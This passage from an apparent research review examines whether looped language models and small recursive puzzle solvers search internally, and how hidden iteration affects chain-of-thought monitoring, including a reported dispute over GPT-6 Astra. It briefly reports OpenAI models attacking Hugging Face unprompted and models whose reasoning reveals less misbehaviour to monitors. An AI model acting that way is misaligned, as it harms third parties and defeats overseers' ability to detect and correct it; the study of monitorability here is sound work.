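For the main test, Lu and colleagues kept 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If the model calculated step by step, the 6 should rise in rank first and the 7 later. Instead, both results rose quickly in the early iterations, and the final result generally ranked higher. The order briefly reversed at around the sixth iteration in most examples. Lu and colleagues mention this as a possible sign of re-evaluation but did not investigate it.

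The result is fairly weak evidence against a hidden version of written reasoning. Huginn may have memorised the answers to such small sums. The comparison token, "the", is a poor control because every digit should rise once the model is predicting a number, so a digit that plays no part in the sum would have been better. The model might also store the 6 in a form that neither lens can read. Similarly, in the permutation networks of Sesodia and colleagues, probes found nodes that the readout missed.

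Huginn's accuracy is also evidence that its hidden iterations don't replace written steps. On GSM8K without written steps, it scored 3.1% with four iterations and 4.9% with 32, and did no better with 256. Lu and colleagues report that it scored 24.9% with written steps, or 38.1% under more lenient marking.

### When the answer stops changing

Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the iteration after which each token's top prediction stopped changing. They decoded only at the end of each complete iteration to avoid layers that the readout can't handle. In Ouro, Parcae and the converted OLMo model, the top prediction was final after one iteration for 76% to 89% of the tokens in the model's reply. In Huginn, it was final for 33% of tokens after one iteration, and for 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations.

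Many of these tokens are easy to predict. Once a model has written "the answer", the next word is probably "is", and one iteration should be enough. The averages are therefore weak evidence about the few tokens where the model has to get a calculation right.

Surprisingly, problem difficulty had almost no effect on how often the top prediction changed. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of competition mathematics. The one exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

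The scores keep moving after the top prediction is final. In the three fast families, 73% to 88% of all the change in the predicted probabilities came afterwards, mostly widening the lead of the token already in front. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, worked out why large changes can leave the choice alone. Suppose answers A, B and C score 5, 3 and 0, so that A leads by 2:

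- If every score rises by 4, A still leads by 2.
- If B falls by 3, A's lead grows.
- If C gains 4, it overtakes B but not A.

Each change is larger than A's lead, so a test based only on the size of the change would treat the answer as unsettled. Luo and Yu applied such tests to multiple-choice questions in Huginn and the smaller Ouro model. After removing shifts common to all the answers, they could call the answer safe even earlier by considering which scores moved and in what direction. This saved a further 22% to 34% of the full run, which for Huginn is about seven to ten of its 32 iterations. They used only 32 questions from each of two benchmarks, and the method needs the final scores, so it can be used to explain a finished run but not to decide when to stop one.

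Continued change in the hidden state therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is revising its answer. A model can also settle early on a wrong answer, so Luo and Yu distinguish agreement with the final answer from correctness.

### What the readout ignores

A steady readout does not necessarily mean that the network has stopped computing. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, which studied networks that follow a ten-node cycle, notes that the latent state may still be computing when the decoded node stays the same for an iteration.

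Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, studied the length of the hidden state in looped models. Most readouts rescale the state before scoring tokens, so the states (3, 4) and (30, 40) give the same prediction. Their difference in length still carries into the next iteration if the loop itself has no rescaling step. Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 million and 129 million parameters, applying the readout and measuring the error at all four iterations. When the readout rescaled the state, the final states reached average lengths of about 39,000 and 56,000, compared with 44 and 77 when it did not.

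Training at every iteration did not stop the hidden states from growing in length, because changing a state's length alone does not change the error at the readout. To test whether length affected the predictions, Sharma and Vu reset each token's state to the length it had after the first iteration. This roughly halved the final length and barely changed the error.

The length of a state also matters because longer states are harder to turn. A sideways step of length 1 turns a state of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but a state of length 1,000 by only 0.06 degrees. The models with the longest states had lost most of their ability to use further iterations, and their predictions after one iteration were nearly as good as after four. Early decoding would suggest that such a model had reached its prediction at once, while the raw step lengths would suggest that it was still doing substantial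 computation in later iterations.

Huginn rescales its state inside the loop, so it shouldn't have this problem. Length is the easiest case to prove, but some directions in the latent state can also have no effect on the readout, and a loop can store intermediate results in them.

### Latent steps that researchers can read

Some hidden reasoning is fairly easy to decode. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examines Coconut and CODI, which feed a model's final latent state back in as if it were the next token. These models repeat across tokens instead of looping layers within a single token, so the results don't carry over directly to Huginn or Ouro.

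Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed their six latent tokens. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when forced to reply without any. This undercuts earlier work that credited Coconut with a parallel breadth-first search on those puzzles. They also trained models that could answer directly, with written steps or with latent tokens, so that all three modes had the same training. On the logic puzzles, latent tokens then gave an advantage of at most 0.4 percentage points over answering directly. The models might still search while reading the question, but their success doesn't come from the latent tokens.

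The models did need their latent reasoning steps for school mathematics. In one problem, someone completes three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the task is to find the total time. The decoded tokens included 30, then 40, then 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution this way for 65% to 93% of the questions answered correctly, depending on the model.

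No such order was found in Huginn, but Huginn was trained differently. Coconut's training replaces written steps with latent tokens one at a time, and CODI learns from a version of itself that writes out its steps, so both kinds of training encourage one step per token. Huginn learned from ordinary text, with no target for any iteration before the last. The search for solutions was also lenient, since it accepted a number anywhere in the top ten tokens.

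### What would show that a model weighs alternatives

None of these trajectories meets the criteria for search. The readout scores every token at every iteration, so a list of high-ranking tokens is not a set of candidates that the model is considering. When Huginn's top prediction changes, one candidate may have replaced another, or a vague guess may have become more precise. An orbit repeatedly returns to the same region, but nothing connects its different points to different answers. Nobody in these studies identified a quantity that tracks how good each candidate is, and the experiments on the state changed its stability or length, not an evaluation of candidates.

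A sudden late jump to the right answer is no better as evidence of search, because a calculation that finishes at the tenth iteration also makes the answer appear then. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, reports such jumps in a small model trained on invented facts, but had only 71 near misses for comparison and did not intervene on the hidden state.

Splicing part of one run's state into another is more informative. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) did this in a converted model and interprets the results as a single program run forward, in contrast to theoretical work in which one latent state holds many candidates at once.

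To test what orbits do, one could remove the circular part of a token's state, leave the rest alone and let the model continue. Park and Rusch removed the flipping in FPRM and a spiral in another puzzle-solving network in the same way. If removing the orbit made Huginn fail at arithmetic, the orbit would be part of the calculation, but it could be a search only if the edit affected a comparison between candidates.

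A test for search needs a question with several possible answers to try, such as which two of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 add up to 14. A model that searches might form the pairs 3 + 8 and 5 + 9 and compare their sums, 11 and 14, with the target. The researcher would train probes to find the pairs and their sums in the latent state, then swap the two sums at an early iteration and leave everything else unchanged. If the comparison decides the answer, the model should now choose 3 and 8. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect, nor should the same swap after the model has made its choice. The researcher would then use longer lists to test whether extra iterations let the model try more pairs.

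## Do small recursive puzzle solvers search or guess?

Hard Sudoku requires choices that chain-following does not, because a cell may have several possible digits. Since 2025, researchers have trained very small looped networks that solve most of a large collection of such puzzles. The same kinds of network solve some ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

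### Trying a digit and taking it back

In Sudoku, every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Suppose a solver has narrowed these four cells to two digits each, while other cells in the same rows and columns are still empty:

| | Column 2 | Column 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A: 1 or 2 | B: 1 or 3 |
| Row 8 | C: 2 or 3 | D: 3 or 4 |

*Constraint propagation* fills in any cell that has only one possible digit, then rules out that digit for the other cells in the same row, column and box. If a clue elsewhere rules out 2 at A, then A is 1, so B is 3 and D is 4. Each step follows from the one before, and the solver never has to undo one.

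Without that clue, every cell has two possible digits and propagation stops. *Backtracking* continues by trying a digit. If D is 3, then B has to be 1 and C has to be 2, which leaves no digit for A. The solver removes the 3, and the 1 and 2 that depended on it, and puts 4 at D.

This trial is a small search because the solver uses the conflict at A to choose between two alternatives. But experienced players recognize this arrangement as an XY-wing and can cross out the 3 on sight. A network that had learned enough patterns like this could solve a hard puzzle without testing alternatives.

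Sudoku-Extreme, the usual benchmark, has 422,786 test puzzles. According to *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), the benchmark rates each puzzle by how many times a conventional solver has to backtrack, but a network may solve it differently. More specific evidence of backtracking would be a wrong digit and its consequences appearing in the network's latent state, then disappearing together after a conflict, while the digits the network had already deduced stayed in place.

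### Two very small networks

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network (HRM) with two looped modules that run at different speeds. Each module is a four-layer transformer with its own latent state. In each cycle, the fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's state, and then the slow module updates once. HRM runs two cycles and then reads an answer from the slow module's state, which completes one *segment*. It can run up to 16 segments, for an effective depth of 4 layers × 3 updates × 2 cycles × 16 segments = 384 layers.

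Training measures the error after every segment, adjusts the weights, and starts the next segment from the current state. Wang and colleagues took the idea of two speeds from the brain, where, they say, slower areas guide faster ones. They write that HRM "excels at tasks that demand extensive search and backtracking".

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It keeps a current answer *y* and a latent state *z*, and receives the puzzle *x*:

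*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), six times

*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*), once

The same network *f* does both jobs, since the presence or absence of *x* indicates which one to do. TRM repeats the seven updates three times per segment, so 16 segments give 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers.

Both networks learned Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that respect the rules. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives these scores:

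| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without recursion | 27 million | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

Maze-Hard has 30 × 30 mazes with long routes, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1. TRM beat several large language models on ARC, though Grok 4 did better, with 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Larger models have since scored far higher, and *ARC-AGI and Small Models* puts the best at 70% to 80% on ARC-AGI-2.

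Enlarging TRM lowered its Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5% when it had four layers instead of two, and to 82.4% when it used separate networks to update the reasoning and the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit such a small training set. Storing the answer and the reasoning in a single state lowered accuracy to 71.9%. Replacing the updates with a method that solves for a fixed point also lowered accuracy.

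Extra depth alone does not explain the Sudoku results. Huang and colleagues, who developed the Equilibrium Reasoners, compared a network of 42 separate layers with one that ran two layers 21 times. Both solved about 94% of the training puzzles, but on new puzzles the unlooped network solved 2.6% and the looped one 32.6%. With more iterations and a training schedule suited to them, the looped network solved 74.7% of the new puzzles.

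### Where the ARC scores come from

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize, which runs the ARC benchmark, tested which parts of HRM mattered. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When the researchers replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM on the public puzzles, so the two-module hierarchy contributed little.

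The outer loop, which passes the state from one segment to the next, mattered much more. Using two segments instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and using eight doubled the score. But most of the benefit came from using more segments during training. A model trained with up to 16 segments and then run for only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Running it for more segments added less than that.

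HRM also learns each ARC task's rule during training, rather than working it out while it runs. When it runs, it receives the new grid and a code that identifies the task, but not the example pairs, so the rule must already be in its weights. Its training data includes the example pairs from the test tasks, though not the answers to the tests. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the 400 tasks used for evaluation, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on the full training set.

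HRM solves many rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each ARC task, and a hand-written majority vote selects the final answer. TRM uses a similar vote over 1,000 copies. ARC scores are therefore poor evidence of learned search, because the network learns each task's rule during training and the vote selects the answer. Sudoku is a better test because its rules never change and the network has to work out each new solution as it runs.

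### Reasoning or guessing?

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM could solve very hard Sudokus but fail on a puzzle with a single empty cell, which any program that applied the rules would fill in at once. On extremely easy puzzles, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. HRM had trained only on hard puzzles. Adding partly completed versions of them to the training data removed these failures and raised the Sudoku-Extreme score from 55.0% to 59.9%.

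On hard puzzles, the average error fell smoothly from one segment to the next, but the error on individual puzzles did not. It typically dropped a little, stayed level for many segments, and then fell to zero almost at once. In other runs, the state kept changing without reaching a solution or settled on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing.

The sudden drop is good evidence against steady refinement, but it doesn't distinguish guessing from search. A backtracking program can also spend most of its time in a wrong branch, with many wrong digits on the board, and finish soon after leaving it. The runs that settle on a wrong answer are better evidence of guessing, because a backtracking program would undo an entry when it found a conflict on the board.

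Ren and Liu scored each board by counting repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. In one puzzle, the wrong answer had fewer repeats than the boards around it, and on the direct path to the right answer the count rose before it fell to zero. A method that accepted only improvements would get stuck at the wrong answer. HRM's behaviour is consistent with this, but Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises this count.

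Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested whether HRM uses information about conflicts. Linear probes on the latent state detected rule violations in rows, columns and boxes with about 90% accuracy by the final segment. Removing the directions the probes relied on did no more harm than removing random directions, so the researchers found no sign that HRM uses the conflict information. This is fairly weak evidence against an evaluation step, since HRM might store the same information in other directions.

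The results for the board itself were clearer. Setting the slow state to zero lowered the share of correct cells by about 7 percentage points at the first segment and 26 at the last. Replacing it with the slow state from another puzzle pushed the output toward that puzzle's clues, even in cells where the original puzzle gave the digit. The slow state evidently holds one developing solution. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM's method as refinement that takes the constraints into account, which doesn't require a second candidate solution.

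### "Search" as movement between attractors

The 2026 workshop paper *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* explains how TRM solves Sudoku-Extreme in terms of *attractors*, which are states, or sets of states, that draw in nearby states. The paper breaks TRM's latent state into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each state using only a few features at a time. TRM formed its first hypotheses early. The features then settled into nearly repeating patterns, which mostly stabilised the answer instead of improving it.

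The starting state determined where each run ended up. Runs separated within the first few steps and moved toward different attractors. Failed runs stayed at a wrong answer. Adding noise to the starting answer and making more attempts brought TRM close to the best published scores without retraining. The paper concludes that TRM performs "adaptive search through an attractor landscape".

In this description, "search" means little more than movement. A ball released on hilly ground rolls into a valley determined by its starting point, without comparing valleys. The failed runs stopped exploring where a search would need to continue. The researchers supplied most of the search by adding noise and extra attempts.

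Huang and colleagues use "adaptive search" in a similarly broad sense for Equilibrium Reasoners, but they also point out that which kind of extra computation helps should depend on the shape of the attractor landscape. If a puzzle has both right and wrong attractors, restarting from a new state gives the network another chance to reach the right one, while more iterations help only if the current state is already near it.

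### Running longer or starting again

This gives a way to distinguish search within a run from sampling across runs. If each run is one guess, extra iterations should stop helping once the state has settled, and new starting states should help much more. A network that backtracks should keep improving with a longer run, because it can abandon a wrong digit without a new starting state.

Extra attempts helped HRM a lot. Ren and Liu disguised each puzzle by swapping digits, for example exchanging all the 3s and 7s. HRM treats the result as a new puzzle. Voting among the answers to the original and nine disguised copies raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Combining these copies with ten saved versions of the network and the easier training puzzles raised it to 96.9%. Ren and Liu argue that deliberate reasoning would gain less from repeated attempts. That is plausible, but a real search with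 a time limit would also benefit from restarting from a different point.

Equilibrium Reasoners gained from longer runs as well. Huang and colleagues trained them with at most 16 steps and then tested them on Sudoku-Lite:

| Steps per run | Starting states | Total steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 84.3% |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 90.9% |
| 256 | 1 | 256 | 94.6% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 96.1% |
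| 64 | 128 | 8,192 | 97.9% |

A single run kept improving long after the 16th step, which is hard to explain if each run makes one quick guess and then keeps it. The comparison with fresh starts is less informative, because the 128 runs together used eight times as many steps as the longest single run. A fair test would compare one run of 1,024 steps with 16 runs of 64 steps each.

The failures also seem to cluster on particular puzzles. If every run had a 90.9% chance on every puzzle, two runs would give at least one right answer 99.2% of the time, but the 128 runs reached only 97.9%. So some puzzles must be hard from almost any start, or the rule that keeps the most settled run sometimes keeps a wrong one.

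A model can also gain accuracy from more steps without trying more possibilities. In *Thinking with Looped Flows*, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 74.5% with eight steps to 97.9% with 128, in single runs. The method divides the same path into finer steps, so the extra steps may simply make it follow that path more accurately.

Longer runs would solve more puzzles even if the solver's state only wandered. To tell wandering from search, one could start the same puzzle from many random states and record when each run solves it. A wandering state would have about the same chance of solving the puzzle in the next hundred steps however long it had already run, but that chance should grow for a search that keeps track of the digits it has ruled out, because fewer are left to try.

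### InfiLoop and latent overthinking

Running a solver for longer can also undo correct work. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, call this *latent overthinking*, by analogy with overthinking in maze networks. They ran TRM on Sudoku-Extreme for 72 updates of its answer state. Between the 36th and 72nd updates, it made 77 digit changes per puzzle and ended with slightly more errors. It also overwrote 20.9% of the correct digits at least once.

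TRM's digits therefore do change between updates, but the changes look more like drift than backtracking. A backtracking program withdraws digits after a conflict, and a solved board has no conflicts. Yet TRM introduced errors into 19.7% of the solved boards that Li and colleagues followed for another 36 updates.

Their own network, InfiLoop, has seven million parameters and does not pass each new output straight to the next iteration. It keeps a running average *h* and moves it part of the way toward the new output *z*:

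*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*ₜ(*z*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁)

*γ*ₜ = *e*ₜ / (*e*ₜ + *βD*ₜ₋₁)

Here *e* is the new output's weight, which the network calculates from that output using a learned score, and *D* is the total weight of earlier outputs. The factor *β*, about 0.44 after training, makes older outputs count for less. If *βD* is 2, a new output with weight 2 moves the average halfway toward itself, and one with weight 18 moves it nine tenths of the way. The network stores only the running totals, so memory use does not grow with the number of iterations.

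InfiLoop solved 97.9% of Sudoku-Extreme and scored 49.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In a separate study of depth on a sample of Sudokus, its accuracy rose from 90.9% at 1,872 effective layers to 92.4% at 3,744 and 92.7% at 24,960. InfiLoop therefore keeps improving beyond 20,000 layers, but the last 21,000 or so add only about a third of a percentage point. Its solutions are also stable, since every puzzle in the comparison with TRM was still solved 36 updates later.

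(How badly TRM overthinks is less certain. Li and colleagues report that its accuracy peaked at 62.2% and fell to 58.1% by 1,872 layers, but their study of depth gives it 83.7% at 24,960.)

InfiLoop's learned score behaves like an evaluation of the board. The median score was 7.25 for completely correct boards, 2.75 for boards with 20 wrong cells, and −0.58 for boards with 33. Before a puzzle was solved, each new output moved the average about 40% of the way toward itself. At the update that completed the solution, the figure was 91%, while on unsolved puzzles it stayed low. Li and colleagues call this "self-verification".

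The score arose with some guidance from training and design. InfiLoop follows TRM's training, which includes a halting output that learns to predict whether the current board is correct. This encourages the latent state to carry information about correctness, which the score can then reflect. The designers also built in the comparison between new and old outputs, so the model had to learn only how to score them.

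The score does affect the result, since accuracy fell from 90.9% to 84.8% when Li and colleagues gave every output of the trained network the same score. This meets part of the causal criterion, but it doesn't show that changing a particular board's score would make the network keep or reject that board. Successive outputs are also revisions of one running average, so they aren't necessarily separate alternatives. With equal scores, InfiLoop still solved about 93% as many puzzles, so most of its ability comes from something else.

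## Whether hidden iteration makes a model harder to oversee

Hidden iteration is a bigger concern in language models that act on computers than in puzzle solvers, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer. Developers monitor these language models for misbehaviour partly by reading the chain of thought, and looping adds computation that never appears there. If training has turned some of that computation into a search, a model could compare several plans and write down only the one it chose.

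*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

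The worry is that looping hides more of a model's reasoning and that the hidden reasoning is search. Either claim could be true without the other. The looped networks of Kohli and colleagues combined stored facts without writing out intermediate steps, but going from one fact to the next involves no choice. The Sokoban agent did choose between two routes for a box, and it did so within two moves, or 18 layers of computation. An ordinary language model with 100 layers has enough layers for a search of that length without looping.

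The first claim can be tested by measuring how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. Testing the second requires evidence from inside the model that it represents alternatives and that its evaluation of them determines the outcome. The public argument over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about the first claim.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, about two days before Astra's release, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that the model uses recurrent depth and would therefore reveal less of its "thinking".

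Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, collected the reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had reconstructed the attack partly by reading the models' chains of thought. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, argued that better monitoring might have prevented it. Others, apparently including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

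OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". After the release, Pachocki said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of an article by Raschka.

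Astra proved harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI's system card, quoted at length in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, describes tests in which monitors with access to different evidence looked for misbehaviour. Astra's chain of thought (CoT) contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models, so monitors that relied on it caught less misbehaviour. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better than before. OpenAI warns in the card that a few more declines like this would leave it with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

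The cause of the decline is disputed. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or to training that put pressure on the chain of thought. *astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the drop but argues that it is too large to fit the earlier trend, so something else must have changed. Possible causes include recurrent depth and training data that now contains many descriptions of AI companies monitoring their models. The size of the drop is a good reason to look for a second cause, but it isn't enough to determine which one is responsible.

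### What extra depth permits

Some of this can be settled by arithmetic. Before a transformer with *L* effective layers chooses a token, it can perform at most *L* layers of computation in sequence. A longer prompt does not raise the limit, because only a written token can carry a result back to the first layer. With *N* tokens of written reasoning, the longest possible sequence before the answer is

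*L* × (*N* + 1).

| Effective layers | Tokens of written reasoning | Longest sequence of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,100 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,100 |

In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) put frontier models at around 100 layers, about the same as GPT-3 six years earlier, and say that developers have scaled up reasoning at runtime 10,000-fold in that time. If GPT-4 was typical and Pachocki's figure is right, Astra has at most about 200 layers. That is far too few to hide the equivalent of a long chain of thought behind a single token. Doubling the depth adds only 100 layers of computation to an answer given without written reasoning, while writing 10,000 tokens first, at 100 layers each, adds a million.

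However, the extra depth also applies to every token the model writes. A 200-layer model that writes 5,000 tokens can take as many sequential steps as a 100-layer model that writes 10,000. In principle, doubling the depth could let a model write half as much, which would leave a monitor with half as much to read.

How much doubling the depth helps also depends on the problem. In a strictly serial task, where each step needs the result of the last, twice the depth gives twice as many steps. But in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for graph connectivity, every two extra layers double the maximum graph size, so going from 32 layers to 64 in theory raises the limit from 128 nodes to about 8.4 million. Search falls between these cases. A network can explore many branches at once, but if each move of look-ahead takes a fixed number of layers, doubling the depth lets it look only about twice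 as far ahead.

The main weakness of this reassurance is that developers choose the depth, and looping makes it easy to increase. InfiLoop, a Sudoku solver from Li and colleagues, has only seven million parameters and still improves beyond 20,000 effective layers. Vegesna and Dahal want to build networks with ten million layers. One token from such a model could involve as many sequential steps as 100,000 written tokens from a 100-layer model. But they also advise scaling written reasoning alongside depth, at least until researchers get good at putting latent reasoning into words.

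For oversight, effective depth matters more than whether the layers share weights. GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini are both looped, but with 106 and 48 effective layers they are no deeper than many ordinary models. An unlooped model with 1,000 layers would be more worrying than either.

### Fewer words from a better model

GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops and also writes shorter chains of thought. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) argues that the two are unrelated. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer reasoning tokens. In OpenAI's previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody took this as evidence that Sol was hiding its reasoning.

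This is a good argument against treating short reasoning as a sign of looping. But a model that writes less because it makes fewer mistakes still leaves overseers less to check, and *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

The effects of looping and capability are also hard to separate, since developers add loops to make models more capable. In Z.ai's comparison, the looped model scored higher than the unlooped one and wrote at most about 15% less. If the loop added 36% more depth, as in GLM-5.4, the looped model could have written about 26% less (1 − 1/1.36) with the same number of sequential steps. So we can't tell from the token counts whether the loop replaced some written reasoning or made the model better and so less wordy.

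Huginn did far better at school mathematics when it wrote out its steps, which suggests that hidden iterations can be a poor substitute for text. The model is small and old by now, so the gap may be narrower in a frontier model.

### Reasoning without a chain of thought

A more direct measure is what a model can do when it has to answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. A model's *time horizon* is how long a person typically needs for questions that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's was about three minutes, and the time horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Redwood Research recommends that companies track this figure, since a model can do at least that much reasoning without a monitor being able to see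 it.

Six doublings between GPT-3 and GPT-5.5 would be a 64-fold increase, but the number of layers hardly changed over that period, so most of the growth must have come from something other than depth. This supports Pachocki's point that monitoring would get harder without any change in architecture.

Astra may have jumped well ahead of this trend. UK AISI estimated its time horizon on mathematics without a chain of thought at about 30 minutes, whereas *astra is hard to monitor* estimates that Astra's general capabilities would have implied five to nine minutes. Going from GPT-5.5's three minutes to 30 would take more than three years at the usual rate of progress, though the two figures come from different tests. UK AISI had little time for testing and cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the questions in training, which would inflate the estimate.

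If the estimate is right, a doubling of depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the minutes a human needs don't measure the number of sequential steps a model needs. A mathematician may spend half an hour trying approaches to a problem that a model solves in one pass because it recognises the type. The time horizon therefore measures how much a model can do unseen, but not whether it used search, calculation or memory.

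### What OpenAI found about architecture and pretraining

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect how hard chains of thought are to monitor. Its two proxies for monitorability are a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and its *controllability*, which is how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought looks like. High controllability is a bad sign because the chain of thought may then be a less faithful record of the reasoning.

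OpenAI reports that better pretraining and "some architectural changes" improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise controllability. It calls its measures of both imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In its summary of the results, OpenAI doesn't name the architectural changes or say how much they helped. The summary is therefore no evidence that looping was one of them, though it is an obvious candidate.

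The study suggests that the September position is a little too simple. Pachocki, who co-wrote the study, may well be right that monitoring would get harder without architectural changes, but some architectural changes evidently make it even harder.

Controllability is a separate problem from hidden depth. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A loop adds steps between tokens, and there is no obvious reason why that alone would raise the rate so much. If OpenAI is right about the causes, removing the loop would leave most of this problem in place.

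OpenAI measured pretraining by perplexity, where lower is better. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better prediction would plausibly bring more unwritten reasoning, because people often write "17 × 6 = 102" without showing their working, and a model that predicts the 102 has to do the multiplication before writing it.

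draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence for this link. The LessWrong post, published on December 5, argues that improving a base model's perplexity reliably increases what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that architectural improvements such as looping can increase this further. It asks every frontier company to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

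The correlation may be strong, but OpenAI's models don't fit it perfectly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved hugely up to GPT-6.2. Redwood's time horizon was doubling about once a year over the same period. Either something besides perplexity was improving unwritten reasoning in those years, or progress was much less steady than the yearly doubling suggests. The flat stretch in perplexity could also be an artifact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text.

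Looping usually lowers perplexity, so the two aren't independent causes. Comparing only models of equal perplexity would miss part of the loop's effect, while comparing only looped and unlooped models would count ordinary gains in prediction as an effect of looping. Separating the two effects requires both comparisons, using models trained on the same data.

### What training can restore

UK AISI's tests suggest that the problem extends beyond one model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

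The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training substantially restored monitorability in models whose chains of thought the researchers had deliberately degraded, for example by compressing them. The training also made undegraded models easier to monitor on three benchmarks. It uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

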